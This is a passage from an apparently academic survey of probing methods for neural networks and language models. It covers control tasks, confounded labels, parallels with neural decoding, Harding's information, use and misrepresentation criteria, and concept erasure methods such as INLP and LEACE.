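The four results lie within a point of each other on the real tags but are far apart on the random tags. The probe with a hidden layer learned almost 93% of the random tags, so its 97.3% on real tags is poor evidence that the vectors are organized by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorized many of the random tags.

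For the last row, Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's initial word vectors through a layer with random weights, which had learned nothing about how words combine. The linear probe still reached 96.3%, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the word alone is usually enough to identify it. Pimentel and colleagues found much the same with BERT. Simple word vectors that ignore context gave a loss of 0.39 bits in English, only 0.16 bits worse than BERT's, and BERT showed no advantage in six of the eleven languages they tested.

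Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identities are easier to read from the first layer, and that the second layer's higher selectivity may make it the better candidate for representing parts of speech.

Control tasks remain in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but selectivity does not measure the probe alone. In the table, the same linear probe scores from 65% to 76% on random tags, depending on the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random model, and concludes that the score depends on both the probe and the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues object to penalizing a probe for memorizing words, since memorizing words is part of knowing a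 language. A perfectly selective probe would show that its accuracy comes from the vectors, but no control task tests whether the rest of the network uses what they contain.

### Labels that vary with something else

A very simple probe can mislead too. Take the earlier network that chooses between "is" and "are", and delete the topic entry *q*, so that the vector consists only of the number entry *p*, which is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. A researcher who doesn't know this trains a probe for topic on 1,000 texts in which topic and noun number agree 95% of the time:

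| | Plural noun | Singular noun |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 475 | 25 |
| Match report | 25 | 475 |

The probe does best by answering "recipe" when *p* is 1 and "match report" when it is −1. These answers are correct for 950 texts, so the probe "for topic" scores 95% using noun number. If it assigns each answer a probability of 0.95, its loss is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits. The topic has an entropy of 1 bit, so the vector carries at least 0.71 bits of information about it.

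The calculation is correct, and noun number is good evidence of topic in these texts. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has a feature for topic in addition to the one for number. New texts from the same source would give 95% again, and a control task would not reveal the problem, since a probe with one input can memorize almost nothing. The problem appears only in texts where number and topic disagree, and the probe is wrong on all 50 of those. It would score 50% on a set with equal numbers of all four combinations of topic and number, but a researcher has to suspect noun number before building such a set.

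Flipping *p* changes "is" to "are", the effect expected of a feature for number rather than topic. The intervention might still seem to confirm the error, because the network relies on the feature that the probe reads.

Real datasets contain many such correlations. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have distinct internal states for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions of each type. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different benchmark, with its own vocabulary and style, and the abductive questions offered two answers while the others offered four. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicted the activation vectors from the benchmark, the number of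 options and the length of the response, then subtracted its predictions. A new probe trained on the remainder scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The experiment can't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the whole of the original result. Every deductive question came from one benchmark and every inductive question from another, so the labels for benchmark and type of reasoning are identical. Subtracting everything linearly related to the benchmark therefore also removes everything linearly related to the type of reasoning, and accuracy would have dropped to around chance whatever the vectors contained. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and propose subtracting only the number of options and the response length as a next step. They do establish that the original 100% accuracy was never evidence for distinct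 types of reasoning, because the same vectors would identify the benchmark just as well. A further test would need deductive and inductive questions in the same format and on the same subjects.

*Excess Separability* (2026) also uses controls to address this concern. It uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, which means comparing two sets of questions that may differ in other ways. Besides a task with random labels, it requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two sets. A probe gets credit only for what it adds to that classifier. This is a sensible standard for any probe whose examples come from a different source for each label, although it controls only for differences that someone has thought to include.

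### Properties the network doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a probe can decode a property from a network even when that property doesn't help with the network's task. This question is separate from the earlier doubt about which property a probe reads.

Researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some networks, they used only training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help these networks choose an answer, because it was the same in every pair. The researchers then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both present and past. The probes were 78% to 83% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Probes of networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs were 80% to 83% accurate, so restricting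 the training data made hardly any difference. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Most of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on a large body of text and distinguished tenses before any training on sentence pairs began. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 63%. That is still above chance, but the procedure that picked out past-tense sentences agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained.

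An artificial task avoids this difficulty. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to determine whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with smaller vectors, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

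None of these networks were transformers, and the probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about linear probes on current language models. But one clear case is enough to show that a property can be decodable from a network that does not need it, and the letter *c* is such a case. Transformers have at least as much opportunity to carry such unneeded information in the residual stream.

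### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists had this argument at about the same time. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Since the early 2000s, researchers have trained classifiers, usually linear ones, to tell what a person is seeing from the pattern across many voxels. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term "decoder's dictum" for the inference, often drawn from such results, that if one can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argue that the dictum is false, mainly because researchers rarely know which information the classifier uses.

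Their best example concerns the primary visual cortex (V1), which neuroscientists understand well. Its cells respond to lines at particular angles, and cells tuned to the same angle form columns. Classifiers can tell from fMRI data which way a striped pattern is tilted, which is puzzling because a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve the columns. The columns may be unevenly distributed, making some voxels respond slightly more to some angles. Alternatively, the classifier may pick up a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the edges of the image. V1 does represent orientation, as the decoder's success suggests, but the decoder may still be reading something that the brain doesn't use.

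Most cells in the brain region MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet classifiers decode the direction better from V1, apparently because V1's overall response has a bias that MT+ lacks. Comparing decoding accuracies to find the brain's motion area would therefore lead to the wrong region, just as relying on accuracy alone may lead to the wrong layer of ELMo.

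Decoding can also succeed when the researcher has misidentified the code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because binary and decimal notation, though different schemes, map systematically onto each other. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, De Brigard also disputes the inference from decoding to representation, on conceptual grounds.

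Researchers can record every activation in a language model exactly, so they needn't worry about the biases of a scanner. But the central difficulty remains, because a classifier uses any information that separates the labels, and exact measurements give it more such information.

### Whether easily read information is probably used

Inferring use from decoding is defensible. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a linear decoder computes a weighted sum, which a single neuron can also do. If a property is linearly decodable from a region, a neuron that receives enough of the region's output could therefore read the property directly. A transformer's attention modules and MLPs could do the same, since they begin by taking weighted sums of the vector's entries. Baker and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that information is probably used if it is present, relevant to the task and easy to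 decode, though they add that this assumption isn't always justified.

This defense is stronger if we consider how the easy format came about. The retina's signals don't separate cats from dogs in any simple way. If a later stage does separate them, the processing in between has reformatted the signals, and training or evolution would be unlikely to produce that reformatting if it had no use. On this argument, the most convincing case is a property that is hard to read from the input and from an untrained network, becomes easy to read after several trained layers, and matters for the task. Raw accuracy at a single layer isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether training made the property easier to read.

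Many results for language models don't fit that description. A probe can easily read plurality from the vector for "knives" before the first layer, so there is no need to explain why the network computes it. Requiring a property to be relevant to the task also excludes little when the task is to predict text, because almost any property of a passage will matter to some word in some continuation, though it may be irrelevant at the place where the probe finds it.

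Even a format that training has created may be a by-product. Baker and colleagues mention an image network trained only to categorize objects. An object's pose was linearly decodable from the network's middle layers, but not from its input or output layer. The network had to give the same answer whatever the pose. Decoding can't show whether the network used pose to work out the category or whether pose became decodable as a side effect of separating the categories.

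The next layer also does not read everything it could. In the two-number network, the topic was just as easy to read as the number, but its weight was zero. A vector with thousands of entries allows a huge range of weighted sums, and the trained weights compute only some of them.

Finally, even when a network does use a property, the probe's weights may point in the wrong direction. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain how this happens when two measurements share noise. Let the vector be (*z* + *n*, *n*), where *z* is the property and *n* is unrelated variation. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers *z* perfectly by subtracting the second entry from the first. The second entry gets as large a weight as the first, although by itself it carries no information about *z*. The network could instead read only the first entry, despite its noise. A researcher who then changed the vector along the probe's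 direction would alter both entries, but only the first would affect the output. Harding therefore treats probes as proxies for how the downstream computation might decode a property, and studies such as *Decodability is Not Causality* pair them with interventions.

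## Harding's test: information, use and misrepresentation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has made the fullest attempt to turn philosophers' conditions on representation into experiments on language models. She takes three conditions that many philosophers already accept and defines, for each one, a result that would show a network meets it. She describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, but says language researchers can in practice treat them as crudely necessary and sufficient.

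### The network as encoder and decoder

Harding divides the network at the activation vector under study, *h*. Everything before *h* is the encoder, which turns an input into *h*, and everything after it is the decoder, which turns *h* into an output. She treats the network's task as a set of inputs plus a measure of how good each output is.

One of her examples is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT, which learned language partly by filling in blanks, correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", although the plural "children" is closer to the blank. A researcher might suggest that BERT represents each noun's number and the sentence's grammatical structure, in which "man" is the subject, and uses both to choose the verb. To test part of this suggestion, we can take the number of "man" as the property and the vector at the blank as *h*.

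On Harding's proposal, activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- *Information:* the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use:* the system uses this information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation:* an activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

### Information and use

A researcher establishes information by finding a successful probe, which for Harding is one whose average loss on unseen inputs falls below some threshold. A low loss guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information, by the bound that Pimentel and colleagues applied to BERT. The grammatical number of "man" passes if a probe fitted on other sentences reliably predicts from the vector at the blank whether the first noun is singular or plural. It fails if no probe does much better than guessing. The test sentences must include many in which the two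 nouns differ in number, since otherwise a probe could succeed by using the second noun's number.

The network counts as using the information if its output gets worse when a researcher reduces the information in the vector and leaves the vector otherwise unchanged. Mutual information can't measure the reduction, because it belongs to a whole set of vectors and not to any single one. Harding instead measures the information in one vector relative to a probe *g*, as the negative entropy of the probabilities that *g* computes from it:

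information in *h* relative to *g* = −H(*g*(*h*)).

If the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so the information is −0.08, close to the maximum of 0. If it gives each label 0.5, the information is −1, the minimum for two labels. The measure depends only on how certain the probe is, so a probe that is certain and wrong also scores the maximum.

The amount depends on the probe, and nobody knows how the decoder reads the vector. Researchers know every multiplication the decoder performs, but this doesn't tell them which patterns in the vector serve as its signal for number. Let *G* therefore be the set of all probes that Harding would accept as plausible proxies for how the decoder reads the property. An intervention *a* meets her *ablate condition* if, for every successful probe *g* in *G*,

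H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*)).

Every plausible way of reading the property from the vector must become less certain. Her *control condition* protects everything else in the vector. For every other property, and every successful probe *g′* that is a plausible proxy for how the decoder reads it,

D(*g′*(*h*) ‖ *g′*(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probe's probabilities before and after the intervention. An intervention that meets both conditions is an *ablate intervention*. The network uses the information if such an intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way".

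Harding uses the example of the man and the children to show why the control condition matters. Suppose an intervention makes a probe for grammatical number uncertain, and BERT then gives "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probabilities, as predicted. But the intervention also changes the sentence structure that another probe decodes, and that structure no longer makes sense. BERT may no longer identify which noun is the subject, so the result doesn't show that it uses grammatical number.

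The phrase "in an expected way" excludes other misleading results. An anonymous referee gave Harding the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". An ablation that changes these to 50% each is evidence that the model uses number. If the ablation instead gives 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the singular verb is still far more probable. The number of "man" therefore passes if a controlled ablation brings the probabilities of "waves" and "wave" close together, and fails if the preference for "waves" stays as strong as before.

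A failure is informative only if the ablation was large enough. Lowering every probe's confidence from 0.99 to 0.98 counts as an ablation under a strict reading of the definition. Harding sees this leniency as an advantage because small changes are less likely to disturb other properties, but such a small change is also unlikely to affect the choice of verb.

No experiment can control for every other property, so Harding recommends controlling for those that appear in rival explanations. This takes little extra work because researchers can fit many probes to the same saved vectors. She also suggests comparing the intervention's effects with those of random changes of the same size. If two properties cannot be separated, she accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

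### Correcting an error

Use helps to explain why a model succeeds, and Harding adds misrepresentation to explain why it fails. A vector misrepresents a property if it leads the decoder to treat the input as having a label that it doesn't have. To test for this, the researcher moves the vector toward the true label and looks for an improvement. Let *q* be any assignment of probabilities to the labels. A *modify intervention* brings every successful probe *g* in *G* closer to *q*,

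D(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < D(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*)),

and meets the control condition for all other properties. A *correct intervention* is a modify intervention that uses the true label as its target. The vector misrepresents the property if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

BERT gets the example sentence right, but suppose it wrongly preferred "wave" and a number probe gave "singular" a probability of only 0.2 for "man". An intervention on the vector that raises this probability to 0.9 reduces the divergence from the true label from 2.3 bits (−log₂ 0.2) to 0.15 bits. If "waves" then becomes more probable, the vector had misrepresented the number of "man", and the feature passes. Otherwise, the mistake had some other source.

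The probes might also have read "singular" with near certainty all along. There would then be almost nothing to correct in the signal, and the fault would lie in how the decoder uses it. Baker and colleagues call this "misuse", and apply the term to the person whose glasses flip the scene.

To find a correct intervention in practice, one can use gradient descent, which changes the vector in small steps that reduce a loss. Harding proposes a loss that combines her two conditions. With *h′* for the edited vector and CE for cross-entropy, it is

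loss = CE(true label, *g*(*h′*)) + Σ λ · CE(*g′*(*h*), *g′*(*h′*)),

where the sum runs over probes *g′* for other properties and λ sets how much each of them matters. The first term pulls the number probe toward "singular", and the others penalize any change in what the remaining probes read.

This test requires an error to correct, so it can't be applied to a model that never gets number wrong, even though that model's vectors might still be capable of misrepresenting number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the three criteria but avoid this limitation by causing an error. They patch information about a property into the vector for an input that lacks the property, and check whether the model becomes predictably more likely to mistake the input for one that has it. In the example, one would patch in the number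 from "The men with the children" and expect the model to produce "wave".

Causing an error is easier than repairing one, but it is weaker evidence. A feature that passes the use criterion will usually pass this version of the test too, since both show only that the output changes with the feature. Harding also warns that patching requires assuming that the borrowed vector represents its own input correctly, which is the kind of thing the test was meant to check.

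Ayonrinde and Jaburi also shorten the use criterion. As stated, it requires that removing the information reduce performance on the relevant tasks, but it doesn't require a control for other properties or a particular kind of decline. The referee's switch from "is" to "was" could therefore count as use. They draw a firmer conclusion than Harding from these looser tests, because they treat the three criteria as sufficient for representation.

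### Probes as proxies for the decoder

Harding's definitions of use and misrepresentation depend on *G*, the set of plausible proxies, and nobody knows which probes belong to it. Harding calls this an open problem and offers two provisional constraints. The linearity constraint admits only linear probes. The size constraint excludes a probe if a smaller one of the same type does at least as well. A linear probe's size is the number of independent directions it reads, and the size of a probe with a hidden layer is the number of hidden units.

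If the decoder reads number in a nonlinear way, the linearity constraint can produce a false negative. Suppose a vector has three entries, *u*, *v* and *w*, each of which is 1 or −1. The noun is plural when *u* and *v* are equal and singular when they differ. The entry *w* is also 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, but the decoder ignores it and chooses the verb solely from the product of *u* and *v*, which gives the noun's number. No weighted sum of *u* and *v* separates plurals from singulars, so a linear probe has to use *w*. If the researcher sets *w* to 0, linear probes can no longer detect number, but the verb stays the same. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use number.

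In the control condition, the same mistake produces false positives. An intervention on number may also destroy information about grammatical structure that only a nonlinear probe could have detected. The linear controls then show no loss of that information, and the researcher attributes the drop in the model's performance to the loss of information about number.

The size constraint carries a similar risk, because training does not guarantee that a network uses the smallest decoder that works. If the network draws on more of the vector than the smallest probes do, an ablation that makes those probes fail may leave intact some of the information the network uses. As a partial remedy, Harding suggests training many successful probes and requiring the conditions to hold for all of them. She also mentions hiding random entries of the vector during probe training, which makes the probe more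 likely to find every place where the information occurs.

Harding interprets Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as another attempt to narrow *G*. The tasks exclude probes that can memorize, on the assumption that the decoder doesn't read the property by memorizing. That assumption is also open to doubt. As Pimentel and colleagues objected, memorizing words is part of knowing a language, and a large network has plenty of capacity for it.

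Admitting every possible probe wouldn't solve the problem. A powerful enough probe can recover grammatical number from almost any vector that still distinguishes the sentences, so an ablation that stopped every probe from recovering it would have to destroy much of the vector, and the control condition would fail.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a more extreme result of the same kind. They say that a network implements an algorithm if there is a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on the network have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, then under mild assumptions every large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for solving it. So some restriction on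 how a network may encode information is necessary, even if linearity turns out to be the wrong one.

The evidence so far mostly favors linearity. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. No group of neurons corresponded to these steps, but researchers found them by rotating the activation space, which is a linear change. However, small recurrent networks have learned nonlinear codes for repeating sequences. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear code in pretrained large language models, though some features, like the circle of weekdays, need more than one direction.

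### Whether a firing pin would pass

Even if a feature passes all three criteria and the researcher has chosen *G* well, Ramsey would still ask whether the feature functions as a representation. His firing pin example shows that the criteria don't settle this. Let the gun's task be to fire when, and only when, someone pulls the trigger. The pin meets the first two criteria, which are tested by decoding and ablation. It also passes the test for misrepresentation: driving a stuck pin forward fires the gun, as the trigger should have done, just as changing the number of "man" to singular corrects a wrong "wave". The pin meets the control condition more easily than a feature in a language model would, since moving it disturbs little else. Yet the gun didn't fire because the pin was stuck, and adding that the pin misrepresented the trigger explains nothing further. Harding's test establishes causal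 use and shows that the effects fit the property, but it doesn't establish that anything serves as a stand-in. It therefore corresponds to the milder version of the representation-reliance test.

The misrepresentation criterion does add something to the use criterion. An ablation shows that losing the information does harm, while a correct intervention shows that a particular value of the feature has the effect its label predicts. But what counts as an error depends on how one describes the network. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as the same. A more complicated algorithm that included this exception would describe the network perfectly, and under that description the network makes no mistake. One therefore has to prefer the simpler, less accurate description to say that the network misrepresents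 the pair.

Varitel semantics, the philosopher Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, offers a reason for such a preference. As Harding summarizes it, a component represents a property if it carries information about the property and this information helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*, which is a robust behavior that selection or learning has stabilized. If training rewarded BERT for matching verbs to their subjects, then choosing "wave" as the verb for "man" is a mistake by a standard that comes from that training.

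Harding's test leaves this part of the theory out because she stipulates the task instead of deriving it from training. She does this to avoid the dispute over whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. Deriving the task would also be complicated, because models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks that none of those stages directly optimized for.

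Even a task that comes from training might not satisfy Ramsey's demand. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training language models is a selective process of the kind that theories like Shea's require. If so, a feature may be in the network because of what it carries information about. But the firing pin is also in the gun because of how it responds to the trigger. Task functions exclude the pin only if "robust" means more than a gun can do, such as reaching the same result in varied circumstances.

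Harding's modify intervention could extend the test because, as she notes, different explanations predict different results from the intervention. The suggestion about the man and the children amounts to an algorithm that finds the subject, looks up its number and chooses the matching verb, and this predicts a whole pattern of results.

| Change to the vector | Predicted verb |
|---|---|
| None | "waves" |
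| "children" becomes singular | "waves" |
| "man" becomes plural | "wave" |
| "children" becomes the subject | "wave" |
| "children" becomes the subject and singular | "waves" |

A single signal from one noun to the verb could not produce this pattern. If BERT produced it, its features would look more like the input-output representations that Ramsey accepts, because the explanation of its success would treat one feature as the number of a noun and another as the structure of the sentence. Ramsey could still object that a gun with two triggers and a lever that selects between them would respond to combinations in the same way, even though its parts represent nothing.

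The gun, however, has no new cases to handle. Geiger and colleagues hold that a good explanation of this kind should predict what a system does on inputs not yet studied. A child who has learned to compare relations among shapes and faces should also be able to compare relations among arrows. Likewise, the features found in BERT would have to produce the predicted pattern for nouns and constructions that were not used to find them. If they did, it would be much more natural to say that they stand in for parts of the sentence, though on Ramsey's method this would still be a judgment call.

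### Features for truth

Harding's test requires the researcher to know how the output should change when a feature changes. For grammatical number this is easy, but for the truth of a statement it often isn't, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain. They propose four standards for a belief-like representation, which a feature can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

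- *Accuracy:* the feature marks statements correctly where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence:* its verdicts are logically consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and survive rewording.
- *Uniformity:* the same way of reading the feature works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- *Use:* the model uses the feature in the way appropriate to a belief when it determines its output.

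Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and their use criterion to hers. They drop misrepresentation as redundant, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. One could argue the same about number. Requiring only that misrepresentation be possible excludes very little, and most of the value of Harding's third criterion lies in the correct intervention.

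Harding's test has no general counterpart to coherence and uniformity, and failures of truth probes show why they matter. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had accurately identified true statements in data without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some of the probes' training had included other negated sentences. Coherence alone isn't enough, since a feature for what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience, because a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that researchers would struggle to read.

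Coherence concerns relations among many states, as a map does, but researchers measure it by comparing a probe's readings. It therefore shows only that an outsider can decode those relations, which does not bring the test closer to Ramsey's demand. A model could encode coherent verdicts on a thousand statements without computing anything from the relations between them.

Use is the hardest of the four to test. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore illustrate the standard with prompts that make the aim clear. In one, someone leaving the house in the rain wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and the model's advice changes from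 the umbrella to the newspaper. That would be evidence of use, because the advice gets worse in the way we would expect if the model had lost this belief. A feature that affected only the answers to true-or-false questions would pass Harding's test for that task, but it would be a poor candidate for a belief, because a belief should also guide the model's advice.

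## Testing reliance by removing a feature

To test whether a model meets Harding's use criterion for a property, researchers erase the information about that property that a probe can read from an activation vector, then run the rest of the model on the edited vector. They compare the resulting change in output with the change after a control intervention, such as erasing the same number of random directions. Harding's ablate condition covers every plausible probe, but researchers have mostly tried to stop linear probes from detecting the property.

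### From a single projection to LEACE

The simplest eraser removes one direction. Let *w* be a probe's weights, scaled so that *w* has length 1. The product *w*·*h* measures how far the vector *h* points along *w*, and the eraser subtracts that much of *w*:

*h′* = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*.

For *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*w* = (1.2, 1.6) from *h* gives *h′* = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's output is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and it is 0 for every other vector treated this way.

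A different probe may still succeed. Suppose plural nouns cluster around (2, 1) and singular nouns around (−2, −1). The projection moves the cluster centers to (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and a new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) separates them easily.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step in *Null It Out*. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a probe and projects all the vectors into its null space, the set of vectors for which the probe outputs zero. It then trains a new probe on the projected vectors, and continues until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes one direction if there are two labels, and up to one per label if there are more. In the example, two rounds would leave every linear probe no better than guessing the most common label, but they would also reduce every vector to (0,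 0).

INLP blocks only linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to word vectors that a linear classifier could sort into male-biased and female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still sorted the words with 85.0% accuracy.

In the example, a single projection would have been enough. The centers differ by (4, 2), and projecting out that direction moves both to (0, 0) without changing any variation at right angles to it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one "mean projection" of this kind blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

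*LEACE* (2023) proves that some linear probe trained with cross-entropy or another convex loss can do better than one that ignores the vector if and only if the labels' mean vectors differ. An eraser therefore only has to make those means equal. A linear probe's average score for a label equals its score at that label's mean vector, so equal means give equal average scores. With a convex loss, variation around the average can't lower the expected loss.

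The method the paper introduces, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal with a single formula:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix *W* "whitens" the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* picks out the directions that vary with the labels, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. Of all erasers that consist of a matrix and a constant, this one changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions when targeting 18 parts of speech in BERT, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe still did better than guessing.

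The guarantee has limits even for linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a weighted sum can still rank vectors informatively when the class means are equal. Suppose a weighted sum gives four plural nouns the scores 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four singular nouns −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are 0, but a cutoff at 0 classifies six of the eight nouns correctly. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset as a whole, so, as Ravfogel and colleagues note, gender could be undecodable across all professions and still decodable among nurses.

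### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the vectors at BERT's last layer, then used the model's final step to score the possible words. In the main runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any erasure.

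| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
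| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last column shows the first control, which removes random directions instead of the property. If this does as much damage as removing the property, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property. For the second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the final step. This should restore the model's accuracy if the erasure removed only the property. It did for coarse parts of speech, but after grammatical relations were erased, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so that erasure had removed other information too.

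Probes detected the boundaries of phrases much better than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, yet erasing them did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero (*p* = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a real correlation, and the amounts removed differed hugely, from 22 directions to 738 of the 768 in BERT's vectors. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for this reason. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation that a probe can detect a property well even when removing it does no harm.

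The best evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is the kind of mistakes it made after that information was erased. In runs where the word was hidden, erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it replaced 200 with nouns or verbs before the erasure and 3,982 after it. A model that had lost information about which part of speech to produce would make this sort of mistake, but general damage gives no particular reason to expect it.

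The size of the effects has held up less well. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties with different erasers. Each cell shows word accuracy after removing the property and, in parentheses, after removing the same number of random directions.

| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
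|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results can't support any claim about use. With the other two erasers, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. These results confirm that the properties matter, but the drop for grammatical relations shrinks from 87 percentage points in the original study to 7 with LEACE. The choice of eraser also affects where a property seems to matter. In *LEACE*'s layer-by-layer comparison, removing part-of-speech information from BERT had its largest effect at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

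### When removal changes nothing

If erasing a property leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use the property, or it may have another copy. Suppose a network stores a noun's grammatical number in two places, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and computes 3*p*₁ + 3*p*₂ to choose the verb. For "knives" the result is 6. Erasing *p*₁ lowers it to 3, and the network still writes "are". A researcher who recorded only the verb would miss the effect. LEACE would erase both copies if they were in the same vector, but a transformer may keep a copy at another position in the text, where a later attention module can retrieve it.

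Later layers can also rebuild what an eraser removed. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT and then trained new probes on the layers above. These probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the erased layer was one of the first seven, but 17 to 46 points when it was higher.

One remedy is to erase the property at every layer. *LEACE* calls this "concept scrubbing", and fits the erasers in order because each one changes the vectors that the next layer receives. In two models from 2023, scrubbing parts of speech raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text and Pythia 12B's from 0.62 to 3.20. Scrubbing random directions left LLaMA's loss at 0.69. Pythia's loss after scrubbing was worse than the 2.66 that a table of how often each token occurs would score on the same text. A model that had lost only parts of speech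 should do at least as well as that table, so some of the damage to Pythia is probably general disruption that the random control didn't reveal.

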